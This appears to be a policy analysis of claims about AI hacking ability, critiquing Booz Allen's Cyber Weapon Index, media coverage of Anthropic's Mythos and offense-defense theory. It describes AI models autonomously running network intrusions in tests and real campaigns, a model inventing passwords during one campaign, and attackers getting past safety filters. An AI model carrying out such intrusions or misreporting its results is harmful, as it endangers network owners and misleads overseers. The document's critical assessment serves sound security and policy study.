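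News coverage can also overstate what a secret model can do. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) credited Mythos with an "apparent ability" to find and exploit flaws in "almost any website or browser". Anthropic had announced flaws in every major browser and operating system, but had made no such claim about websites in general. Anthropic's *Attack Navigator* describes the model's skill as "approaching the most skilled human researchers", close to what the company said in April. It adds that the attackers Anthropic studied were misusing generally available models.

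News coverage sometimes also leaves out the source of a claim. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports in its summary that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, without attributing the count to OpenAI. The omission did little harm because Mozilla's severity ratings support the number, but it would matter more for a figure that nobody outside the company had checked.

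Journalists covering AI have long relied heavily on company announcements. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that nearly 60% of articles on AI in a sample of British news outlets centered on companies' products, announcements and initiatives. The study predates ChatGPT and did not measure exaggeration, but it helps explain why a company's choice of emphasis can have so much influence.

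### What the companies stand to gain

The most obvious incentive is sales. OpenAI launched a model for security professionals three days after it warned about Astra, and Booz Allen announced a product the same day it released its ranking.

Investors may also respond to such claims. Semafor reported that after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, investors offered to back the company at a valuation of $800 billion, more than double the level of two months earlier. It called the two events "not unrelated." However, Anthropic's annualized revenue had also risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months. That growth alone could explain much of the increase in valuation, and nobody has separated its effect from that of Mythos. A company that expects to sell shares to the public has a reason to welcome news of either a new model or rising revenue.

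Alarm about cyberattacks benefits defense companies and their investors more directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026) reports that investors and a Booz Allen executive told a March 2026 conference that hackers had "fully automated" their attack capabilities within the past six months. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. One of the investors, Gilman Louie, told the same audience that $6 trillion in projected global defense spending was driving private money into defense technology. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen predicted another wave of attacks using zero-days found by AI within 30 to 60 days. In May, Google reported that one criminal group had used AI to find a zero-day, which gives his forecast some support but falls well short of a wave.

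Regulation can give a company reasons to exaggerate its models' abilities or to play them down. Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. But the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, has testified that the latest models do not reflect a sudden jump in capability. Companies that wanted only to frighten lawmakers would be unlikely to let their industry body say this, though companies that feared strict rules might. When the same companies have motives for both alarm and reassurance, nobody can tell from those motives which is justified.

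Some of the alarm is probably sincere. Business customers don't usually want to hear that a product is dangerous, and OpenAI paused profitable work over the summer. People can also profit from a warning they believe.

A company's motive to exaggerate makes its claims weaker evidence without making them evidence for the opposite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could make 100 alarming claims, of which 40 are true. If it is careful, it publishes the 40 true ones and, by mistake, six false ones, so 87% of its published claims are true. If it has a strong motive to exaggerate, it publishes the 40 true ones and 30 false ones, so 57% are true. Readers should trust the second company much less, but a claim it publishes is still more likely to be true than one picked at random from the 100, which has a 40% chance.

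A company's motives matter even less once outsiders have checked its claim. Anthropic gained from saying that Mythos Preview was exceptional at building exploits, but Epoch AI's index later put the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

### What the Cyber Weapon Index measures

In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models and averaged two scores for each. It calls its ranking the Cyber Weapon Index.

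The first score is for finding flaws in compiled software, which consists of machine instructions that are hard for people to read. The test used a small program in which the testers had planted a flaw, and a large software library in real use that had a genuine, unpublished flaw.

The second score measures how well a model carries out an intrusion, in seven stages from scouting to full control. The test network used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across a company's computers. Each model tried to gain control of the whole network, both with a stolen employee login and without one. Booz Allen based the score on the network's logs rather than the models' claims, which was sensible because Claude had invented passwords during the GTG-1002 campaign.

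| Model | Developer's country | Finding flaws | Carrying out the attack | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | US | 0 | 27 | 13 | Getting in |

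Four of the 18 models took full control at some point, but Booz Allen counts only Mythos as able to complete the attack. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, inferred from one of the charts that a model apparently has to succeed reliably to count. Mythos succeeded in every attempt with a stolen login, but Booz Allen doesn't say how many attempts there were. If there were only three, a model that succeeds half the time would have a one in eight chance of a perfect record.

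Booz Allen's scores for finding flaws are hard to reconcile with its text. The firm writes that American, Chinese, open and closed models all scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 models have a total of zero for finding flaws. Either those eight did not take the test or the scoring works in a way the firm does not explain. Booz Allen also writes that all nine "frontier API models" scored zero on the real flaw, and then that Anthropic's leading models identified it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this second conflict. Perhaps the nine did not include Anthropic's models. Either way, the result comes from one flaw in one library, which is too little evidence to establish a "major dividing line" between models.

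### The harness and the missing defenders

For the ranking, every model entered commands one at a time, without a harness. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and found that it "rivaled" Mythos. This makes the ranking a less reliable guide to danger, because an attacker would use a harness too. The firm reached the same conclusion and recommended testing whole systems. It had not tested Chinese or open-weight models with optimized harnesses, but thought fully capable combinations probably existed.

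The Next Web wrote that the harness had closed a gap of 67 points, the difference between Sonnet 5's score of 13 and Mythos's 80. But Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness. If the harness raised Sonnet's attack score to Mythos's 86 but didn't improve its ability to find flaws, Sonnet's index would be 43, just over half of Mythos's.

Booz Allen describes the network as "defended". It mentions sensors that detect intrusions, but no security team, and it doesn't say whether anything tried to stop the models. Sanabria assumed nothing did. The firm also calls its results "independently verified", meaning it checked them against its own logs and sensors. No outside group appears to have repeated the tests.

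Sanabria also complained that the firm gave no costs, since even a five-figure bill might deter criminals who can earn easy money with old methods. Cost may be a smaller obstacle than he thought. A few months later, using GPT-6.2 Astra to break into UK AISI's Zero Energy network typically cost less than $200, though no security team was defending the network.

### New rankings within weeks

Booz Allen first updated the index a week after publishing it. The new edition of *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) keeps the original text and adds an addendum whose rankings replace the old ones where noted. According to Sanabria, GPT-6 Astra became the second model, after Mythos, that could complete the attack reliably.

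On 28 October Booz Allen expanded the index to 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, and three models could now complete the attack. The *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) reports that Opus 5 gained full control in every attempt, with and without a stolen login. Yet the highest American score for carrying out attacks was still 86, and the firm doesn't explain what a model would have to do to score higher.

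The quick changes support Booz Allen's case for measuring models repeatedly, and they make any single ranking a weak basis for long-term policy, especially toward China. In September the firm saw "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, but the American models in its table averaged 38 points and the Chinese ones 19. These averages don't show parity, though they aren't a fair comparison of the two countries because the Chinese group included several smaller models.

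In October, the firm wrote that American leadership was holding while China gained ground. The best Chinese score for carrying out attacks had risen from 47 to 70, but over the same period the number of Chinese models in the top ten fell from three to one. Some American models refused to attack, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8, for which Booz Allen had no special access. Their rankings therefore reflect their developers' rules as well as their skill.

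The firm also now called the models "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of AI, although it described the tests much as before.

### How a forecast changed as others repeated it

In September, Booz Allen wrote that within six months "most models" would be able to complete the attack. It didn't explain how it made this forecast. A released model doesn't usually improve by itself, so the firm presumably meant later versions or models with better harnesses.

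Others soon repeated the forecast in different words. OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks*, a brief for security professionals, presented the forecast as a deadline. The Chinese trade site CBINEWS also put it in a headline, *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* ("Within six months at most, several large models will match Mythos's weaponization capability") (2026).

| Source | What will happen within six months |
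|---|---|
| Booz Allen | Most models will be able to complete the attack by themselves |
| The Next Web | Most of the 18 models will reach Mythos's level |
| Sanabria | All models will do extremely well on both tests |
| CBINEWS, headline | Several large models will match Mythos's ability as a weapon |
| OODA Loop, headline | Companies will run out of time to prepare for automated attacks |

The original forecast was about one test network. The Next Web and CBI extended it to Mythos's ability in general, including finding flaws. Sanabria, who was criticizing the index, changed "most" to "all". OODA Loop's headline is about real attacks on companies, which depend on criminals' choices as well as models' abilities.

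Booz Allen itself had already dropped a qualification. It describes a "controlled network environment" in the methods section, but writes on the summary page that a model can complete the attack against "a real network". In the full headline of *Booz Allen*, ExecutiveBiz writes that a leading AI model "Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided" and doesn't mention a test.

### From one test network to "overmatch"

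Booz Allen's report begins with three incidents from outside the firm's own tests. It describes GTG-1002's campaign, which Anthropic reported in 2025, as "conducted almost entirely by AI", close to the strongest wording in Anthropic's public post. It leaves out that people gave approvals, that Claude invented passwords and that few intrusions succeeded. Booz Allen treats Anthropic's disputed account as fact in its own argument, without mentioning that nobody outside Anthropic had publicly confirmed it.

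Booz Allen attributes the Hugging Face attack to "an AI model", although about 700 agents took part. It is more careful about the August campaign against an Asian government, writing that "suspected" Chinese actors had "reportedly" used autonomous AI.

The argument for overmatch then goes as follows. One model can already take over a network by itself, and others are close behind. Anyone can download some of these models, and American law doesn't reach the foreign ones, so the United States "cannot regulate its way to cyber advantage". Matching attackers isn't enough, because most defenders still work at human speed. The United States must therefore lead in both defense and offense.

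Booz Allen's tests support the claim about Mythos, at least for one network, and its point about open-weight models is largely right. But it presents no test that supports the need for better offense. It says defense without offensive innovation "cedes initiative", but describes no case in which an attack capability made a network safer. Its findings could just as well support spending the money on defense. In its tests, decoys and similar measures reduced attackers' success by more than 95%, and it expects AI to begin favoring defenders within one to two years. Most of its detailed recommendations are defensive, such as deadlines for power and water companies to prove that they can contain an intruder.

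Overmatch, an overwhelming advantage over a rival, is also a goal that only one side can reach, whereas the United States and China could both protect their networks well. If Chinese planners adopted the same goal, the result would be a security dilemma.

### What Booz Allen sells

Booz Allen would profit from almost everything it recommends. It develops "military-grade offensive and defensive products" for American defense and intelligence customers, according to Help Net Security's *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure* (2026). In 2024 it won a three-year, $421 million order under a federal program for monitoring government networks. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Launches General Availability of Vellox Reverser* also mentions a more recent $44.3 million contract to provide cybersecurity for the Defense Department's chief information officer.

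In May 2026, Booz Allen published a policy paper that asked for faster procurement, more flexible contracts and a larger role for private companies in government cyber operations (ExecutiveBiz, *Booz Allen Calls for AI-Speed Cyber Policy Overhaul*). In September, it announced the index together with Vellox Labs Guile, a product that plants false signals in a network to lead AI attackers toward decoys (Booz Allen, 2026, press release).

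The 95% figure comes from the firm's own tests of this approach and has no stated baseline. A drop in attackers' success rate from 60% to 3% is a 95% reduction, but so is a drop from 2% to 0.1%. The Next Web was right to warn that nobody had verified the figure and that it supports the product. But the firm's government work gives it experience with real attacks that many of its critics lack.

### The developers' argument about China

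Anthropic and OpenAI have both used competition with China to argue for policies they want, although neither sells overmatch. Anthropic's Logan Graham asked Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and the company later called for a "decisive lead" in its Mythos announcement.

OpenAI has made a broader race argument. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, the company warned that America's lead over China was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Granting these requests would loosen the rules OpenAI faces, so a company that wants less regulation can use the race argument as easily as one that wants more.

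The developers have some evidence that China is close behind. The US government's standards agency, NIST (2026), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, UK AISI's undefended network. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, with the closed models that led the field half a year earlier.

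A lead of six or seven months is valuable if defenders use the best models to find flaws and then repair them before a rival has a model that can find the same ones. Limits on chips might extend the lead, because large searches for flaws need a lot of computing. This is the best case for the developers' argument, and it doesn't require anyone to attack first.

But repairs have so far been too slow to take full advantage of the lead. Seven months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported. Some of the reports were recent, but many flaws would still have been open when a rival seven months behind caught up. A longer lead would help, and paying people to repair software faster would help no matter who was ahead.

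Having better models also doesn't guarantee an advantage over foreign hackers, who may use the same models. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Chinese spies got access to Claude and used it, so America's lead helped them. In such cases, controlling who uses the models matters more than which country builds the best one. Booz Allen's table has the same weakness. It lists a country beside each model, although anyone can download several of the Chinese ones.

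Open-weight models limit how much either kind of control can achieve. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, these models have become so useful for hacking that governments can no longer restrict such abilities to well-meaning users. This is probably right for many ordinary tasks, but less so for the hardest. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of Semgrep said that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude at detecting one common type of flaw, a result his company had published under the title "We have Mythos at home". He also said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits.

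Rivals can also adopt each other's claims. The same article reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called the company's new system "China's version of Mythos". An American who wants more spending can cite this as proof that China is catching up, but Zhou has the same commercial reasons to exaggerate as an American vendor.

### The case against talking of a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, of having one, and of somebody winning it. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages people to see the other side as an enemy and can push governments into a contest they might have avoided. An actual race rewards developers who cut corners on safety. Winning could give one group too much power, and fear of losing could lead to conflict. The paper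 suggested describing AI as a project that could benefit everyone, to make cooperation easier.

A country may really be racing even though saying so makes matters worse, so this argument doesn't show that the developers are wrong about China. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also had no evidence about today's hacking abilities. The test break-ins of 2026 do fit their warning about safety, since several companies gave powerful models too little supervision. But carelessness alone could explain those failures, and none of the companies' reports shows that competition caused them.

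Research on threat inflation examines whether the danger is as large as people claim. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) argued that officials in Washington were predicting catastrophic cyberattacks without evidence the public could verify. They compared these predictions to the claims that preceded the Iraq War. They also warned of a "cyber-industrial complex" of companies that supply the government with security products and help create the demand for them. They wanted officials to drop the apocalyptic language, declassify the evidence and stop treating very different dangers as one.

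Booz Allen fits much of this description. It measures the threat, sells a remedy and asks the government to set deadlines that would increase demand. Unlike in 2011, however, some of the evidence is public. Booz Allen published its scores and an outline of its method, UK AISI has independently seen models complete intrusions, and Hugging Face confirmed a real one. The charge of threat inflation is therefore convincing against particular claims, such as the unexplained six-month forecast and the need for overmatch, but not against the claim that AI can hack.

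Tom Johansmeyer made a similar argument about AI in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank. He compared fears of AI attacks with the long history of cyberwar predictions. In 1993, two RAND analysts announced that cyberwar was coming. Two decades later, the scholar Thomas Rid argued that it had never happened, and Johansmeyer thought Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine had also fallen short of expectations. He worried that governments would treat AI hacking as a military threat too early and escalate conflicts by trying to deter it.

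He went further and wrote that hyperbole, not AI, was the threat to cybersecurity. The Hugging Face attack makes that hard to maintain. He also complained that warnings about AI relied on words such as "could" and "may". These words show that a claim is a forecast, but removing them would make the claims less accurate, as the history of Booz Allen's forecast illustrates.

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. Four of the five authors work for Cisco or for Dreadnode, which builds AI hacking agents. They agree that cyberattacks have never decided a war, but they attribute this to the limits of human labor, such as how many exploits a team can write and how many targets it can attack at once. They argue that if AI removes those limits, cyberattacks could do as much strategic damage as bombs.

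The central idea is to compare the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker disables ten power stations a week and engineers can restart twelve, so the damage doesn't accumulate. If AI lets the attacker disable fifteen a week, three more stay out of service each week. After ten weeks thirty are down, even though engineers could have restarted any one of them quickly.

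Bahrami and colleagues are too optimistic in hoping that AI benchmarks can track this danger as rigorously as armies track the range of missiles. A missile's range doesn't change much with its target, whereas a model's hacking score depends on the network, the harness and the budget. Human labor may also not have been the main obstacle. Bahrami and colleagues themselves point out that cyber weapons can stop working when the target's systems change, and that revealing one lets the victim repair the flaw it exploits. AI could help attackers replace lost exploits faster, but it can also help defenders make repairs faster, so damage wouldn't necessarily accumulate just because attacks were faster.

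## Does AI favor attackers over defenders?

Booz Allen expects AI to begin favoring defenders within one to two years. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the main danger is defenders failing to keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles. Both accept that AI can hack, but they disagree about whether it favors attackers or defenders. A model's score on a hacking test can't settle that, because attackers and defenders can both use the model.

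### Why a belief in offense is dangerous

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when states that only want to be safe can avoid threatening each other. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any rival's coast and cut off its trade. Jervis argued that how severe the problem is depends on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on whether attack or defense has the advantage.

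He divided the second issue into two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The other is whether a state does better by striking first with the forces it has or by waiting.

The relative cost of attack and defense matters most for arms races. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state adds $100 million of forces. If offsetting each dollar of attack costs 50 cents, its neighbor feels safe again after adding $50 million. The first state may respond with $25 million, and the additions soon shrink to almost nothing. If offsetting each dollar costs two dollars, the responses are $200 million, then $400 million, and they keep growing. Whether striking first gives an advantage matters most in a crisis, because if it does, a state that merely fears a war has a reason to start it.

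Leaders act on the danger they perceive, even if they misjudge it, so a false belief can cause both problems. Jervis's main example is 1914. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced Europe's leaders that attackers would win the next war quickly too, and both sides thought whoever moved first could gain a decisive lead. Then trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

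Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) argued that the belief that attack has the advantage was a principal cause of the war. When attack seems easy, threats provoke faster and stronger reactions, and governments guard their military secrets more closely. (Secrecy presumably also makes the belief harder to correct.) Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* (1984) connected the belief to relations between armies and civilian governments. Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* later applied the phrase to American views of hacking.

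Believing in defense isn't always safer, though. Britain and France expected defense to dominate after the First World War, so they kept a relaxed military posture. Jervis thinks this could have worked if Germany had been content, but Germany was looking for ways to break a stalemate. In 1939, the Allies were so sure of defense that they never seriously considered attacking while the German army was fighting in Poland.

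Later theorists have also questioned whether making attack easier always leaves states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model of two states to argue that states do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one.

Jervis's theory was about armies that seize territory, and it may not fully apply to hacking. A spy who copies a ministry's files hasn't disarmed the ministry, so easy theft gives a state much less reason to strike first than the generals of 1914 thought they had. An attack that shut down an opponent's military networks would be closer to the case Jervis described.

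### Slayton's objection to a single answer

Slayton (2017) wrote in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* that most scholars and policymakers claimed computer networks favor the attacker. The usual reason is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard them all. Slayton thought such sweeping claims were misguided because the balance depends on the skills and technology of the organizations involved. She weighed value as well as cost, so a cheap attack that gains nothing is a poor investment, and an expensive defense may be worth the money if it protects something valuable.

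Slayton's test case was Stuxnet, the program that damaged equipment at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes it as an American and Israeli attack that used four zero-days. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Slayton's article estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and calls it relatively ineffective. Sabotaging machinery is often harder than stealing information, because the attacker also has to understand the machinery.

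According to the brief, attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals are relatively simple and many defenders manage their systems badly. Stuxnet is only one case, and an unusually ambitious one. Analyzing a successful theft with a stolen password would give the opposite answer, which fits Slayton's argument that the balance varies from case to case.

Slayton wrote before AI could do much skilled security work. If the advantage depends on skill, AI should most help those with the least of it, who could be amateur criminals or a hospital with one overworked technician. The criminal only needs the AI to succeed occasionally, while the hospital has to install it, check its advice and follow that advice without disrupting patients' care.

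### An illustration with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their model predicts that more searching for zero-days helps the attacker at first and the defender later. AI has a similar effect to higher investment, since it lets each side find more flaws for the same money.

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws. The defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws that only the attacker knows.

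If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10 at random, they will on average have one in common, which leaves 9 that only the attacker knows. If each finds 50, they will share about 25, leaving the attacker with 25. If each finds 90, they will share about 81, leaving the attacker with 9 again. The attacker's advantage grows at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, then shrinks as the defender finds nearly all of them.

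This assumes that the defender patches every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. If the defender patches only half of them in time and each side finds 90 flaws, the attacker can use the 9 that the defender missed plus half of the 81 that both found, a total of 49.5.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender patches all it finds | If it patches 90% | If it patches 50% |
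|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |

In the last column, more searching never helps the defender. If the defender patches a share *q* of what it finds, the attacker can use 100*p*(1 − *qp*) flaws, a number that peaks at *p* = 1/(2*q*). When *q* is one half or less, that number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw. Better search tools for both sides therefore hurt a defender who patches less than half of its known flaws in time.

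*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) expresses the balance between armies as a ratio of costs, and the model can similarly compare the attacker's effort with the defender's. Suppose one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the defender has found and patched 90 of 100 flaws, the attacker needs 10 units of effort to expect to find one that the defender missed, a ninth of what the defender used. The two efforts become roughly equal only when the defender has found and patched 99. This comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because one defender's patches work against every attacker.

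### What the illustration leaves out

In the basic model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left.

The first assumption may be the least realistic for AI. If attacker and defender use the same model, they may find many of the same flaws. If both find the same 50 flaws, the attacker can use none of them if the defender patches them all, and 25 if it patches half. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might overlap more than human experts do, which would favor the defender, but they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They also cited evidence, which they considered inconclusive, that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find. That would put much of the software of the time near the low end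 of the table, where more searching helps the attacker.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that people with little programming experience are using AI to write software that ends up inside companies. If AI adds new flaws to code faster than defenders can find them, defenders will never get near 90%.

The illustration also counts all flaws equally, though many never lead to an exploit, and it leaves out stolen passwords, alarms and recovery. It gives only an average, but an attacker may need just one good flaw. If each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws and the defender patches every flaw it finds, only one is left, but the attacker has a 99% chance of knowing about it.

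### What defenders have gained

Making flaws easier to find most clearly benefits companies that write software, because they can repair a flaw once for all their customers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in July 2025. According to Google, only attackers had known about the flaw until then. SQLite's developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it, and Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. The repair was valuable whether or not attackers already knew about the flaw.

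The US defense research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, in which AI systems found, exploited and patched flaws in real open-source projects without human help. Automatic patching is important because it could raise both *p* and *q* in the illustration. But a patch that passes its tests can still break something else, so maintainers may want to review it before release.

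AI can make security testing affordable for organizations that can't pay human experts to attack their networks. IBM found that companies that used AI and automation extensively in security saved more than $2 million per data breach on average. AI may not have caused the savings, since companies that buy such tools may also have better staff and backups.

A head start helps defenders much more if they patch quickly. Suppose attackers find 50 of 100 flaws. Defenders would also find 50 with the same model, but early access to a better one lets them find 90. If they patch every flaw they find, the better model cuts the number of flaws attackers can still use from 25 to 5. If they patch only half, it cuts that number from 37.5 to 27.5. Slow patching likewise reduces the benefit of Project Glasswing's head start.

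### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects an organization only after someone installs it. Until then, its release can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. 48% said a lack of staff or expertise held them back, and 47% cited worries about downtime. A water company can't restart its pumps whenever a supplier releases a patch, and some old equipment no longer gets patches at all.

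The survey comes from TXOne Networks, which sells security for such equipment, and it covers few organizations in each industry. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey that found a similar problem in ordinary businesses, only 32% of which had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The share that installed them in that time could be lower, because some businesses may not follow their policies, or higher if many computers update themselves.

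Attackers appear to be exploiting flaws faster. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. If the last figure were typical, even a company with a two-week patching policy would be far too slow.

These figures come from an online tracker and need a lot of caution. The more recent years may look faster simply because they are recent. By the April 2026 count, attackers had had eight years to exploit a flaw published in 2018 but only weeks to exploit one published in March 2026, so any slow exploitation of the newer flaw would not have happened yet. If the tracker groups flaws by year of publication, its average time to exploitation would fall even if attackers had not sped up. A fairer measure would be the share of flaws exploited within 30 days of publication, counting only flaws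 that are at least 30 days old.

### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model describes what defenders gain if they invest more, but many defenders don't. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations," which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. In the UK survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

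Neglecting security could be a reasonable gamble as long as skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small firm has a 10% chance of bringing in $20,000, or $2,000 on average. If the attack takes $5,000 worth of an expert's time, it isn't worth attempting. If AI can do the same work for $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though neither the attack nor the firm's defenses have changed.

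Attempting an attack has probably become much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's NCSC that a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. The best public model at the time completed just over half of the attack, and Mythos Preview finished a similar one weeks later. However, the £65 covers only computing, and a criminal also has to find victims, collect the money and avoid arrest.

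According to IAPS, a single attacker reportedly used AI against nine Mexican government organizations in early 2026, compromised hundreds of internal servers in under two months, and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. This case fits Murphy and Stone's argument, though it can't show how far the attacker would have got without AI. In August 2025 they predicted that attacks would soon rise dramatically. A year later, the public record did not clearly show such a rise, but many small victims never notice or never report a break-in.

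Murphy and Stone may also underestimate how much weak organizations gain from strong ones. They acknowledge that a small firm benefits from Apple's or Google's security when it uses their devices or services. For example, a shop that keeps its records in a well-run cloud service doesn't need to patch its own server. The benefit is smaller if the firm relies on custom software, and very small if it uses a weak password.

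### Who gets the best models

Defenders also differ in which models they can use. IAPS noted in April 2026 that Project Glasswing's known members were mostly large technology companies. They did not appear to include the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric. Anthropic has since admitted more organizations. Price is another obstacle, since few volunteers will spend thousands of dollars searching for flaws in free software when reporting them earns little or nothing.

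Access can also end suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country can end up in the same position as a trailing-edge firm, facing attackers who have AI while another government decides whether the country's defenders may have it too.

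The restrictions also affect attackers. In a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the open-weight model Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. An attacker who has to rely on open-weight models is therefore at a disadvantage in building difficult exploits, but may not need them against a firm that is months behind on its updates.

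Safety filters block defenders as well as criminals. OpenAI's Daybreak program relaxes the filters for vetted security professionals, but a small firm that is being hacked may not have time to apply.

Filters help defense overall if they stop many criminals and delay a few defenders, so a high refusal rate alone does not show that they favor attackers. But filters do more harm than good if serious attackers trick them or switch to open-weight models while honest users give up. To tell which is happening, researchers would need refusal rates for real defensive requests and evidence of how often attackers get help anyway. OpenAI's tests provide part of the refusal data and a little evidence about attackers, limited to outside attempts to defeat Astra's filters.

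### What would show that offense is favored

Even if a company is right that its model is better at hacking, that is little evidence about whether AI favors attackers over defenders. For example, suppose attacks on a group of similar companies succeed 20% of the time when neither side uses AI.

| | Defender without AI | Defender with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 20% | 5% |
| Attacker with AI | 60% | 15% |

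A developer who tests only the attacking side will truthfully report that AI triples the success rate of attacks, from 20% to 60%. But when both sides have AI, the rate is 15%, lower than it was before AI. If that rate were 40% instead, AI would favor the attacker, and the developer would still report the same test result. Most published tests resemble the lower left of this table, since they measure an AI attacker against a network without an AI defender, and often without any human defenders either. UK AISI, Irregular and Booz Allen don't appear to have published results for all four combinations.

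Even that experiment would need to record costs. A defense that cuts successful attacks to 15% isn't worth buying if it costs more than the damage it prevents, and an attack that succeeds 60% of the time may not be worthwhile if each attempt is expensive. By Slayton's reasoning, researchers would also have to repeat the comparison for different pairs of opponents, such as a spy agency against a bank and a lone criminal against a clinic.

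The 100-flaw illustration suggests three further measurements: how often two teams searching the same code with AI find the same flaws, how many machines in use have a fix installed before attackers start using the flaw, and whether programmers who write code with AI add serious flaws faster than defenders remove them. Researchers could test the first of these directly.

Records of actual harm are needed too, and IAPS recommends a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect them in the United States. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so counting all break-ins and losses by type of organization would be more useful than counting AI attacks. If losses rose at poorly defended firms but fell at those with fast patching and their own AI tools, that would support Woodward and Rogoyski's view that AI helps well-resourced defenders while others fall further behind. If losses rose just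 as quickly at both, that would be much better evidence that AI favors attackers than any score on a hacking test.

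## How governments responded

Governments had no records of losses from AI hacking when they responded to it. Judging by what they cited in public, American officials relied mostly on what companies told them, while British officials also had test results from their own government.

### Congress and the GTG-1002 report

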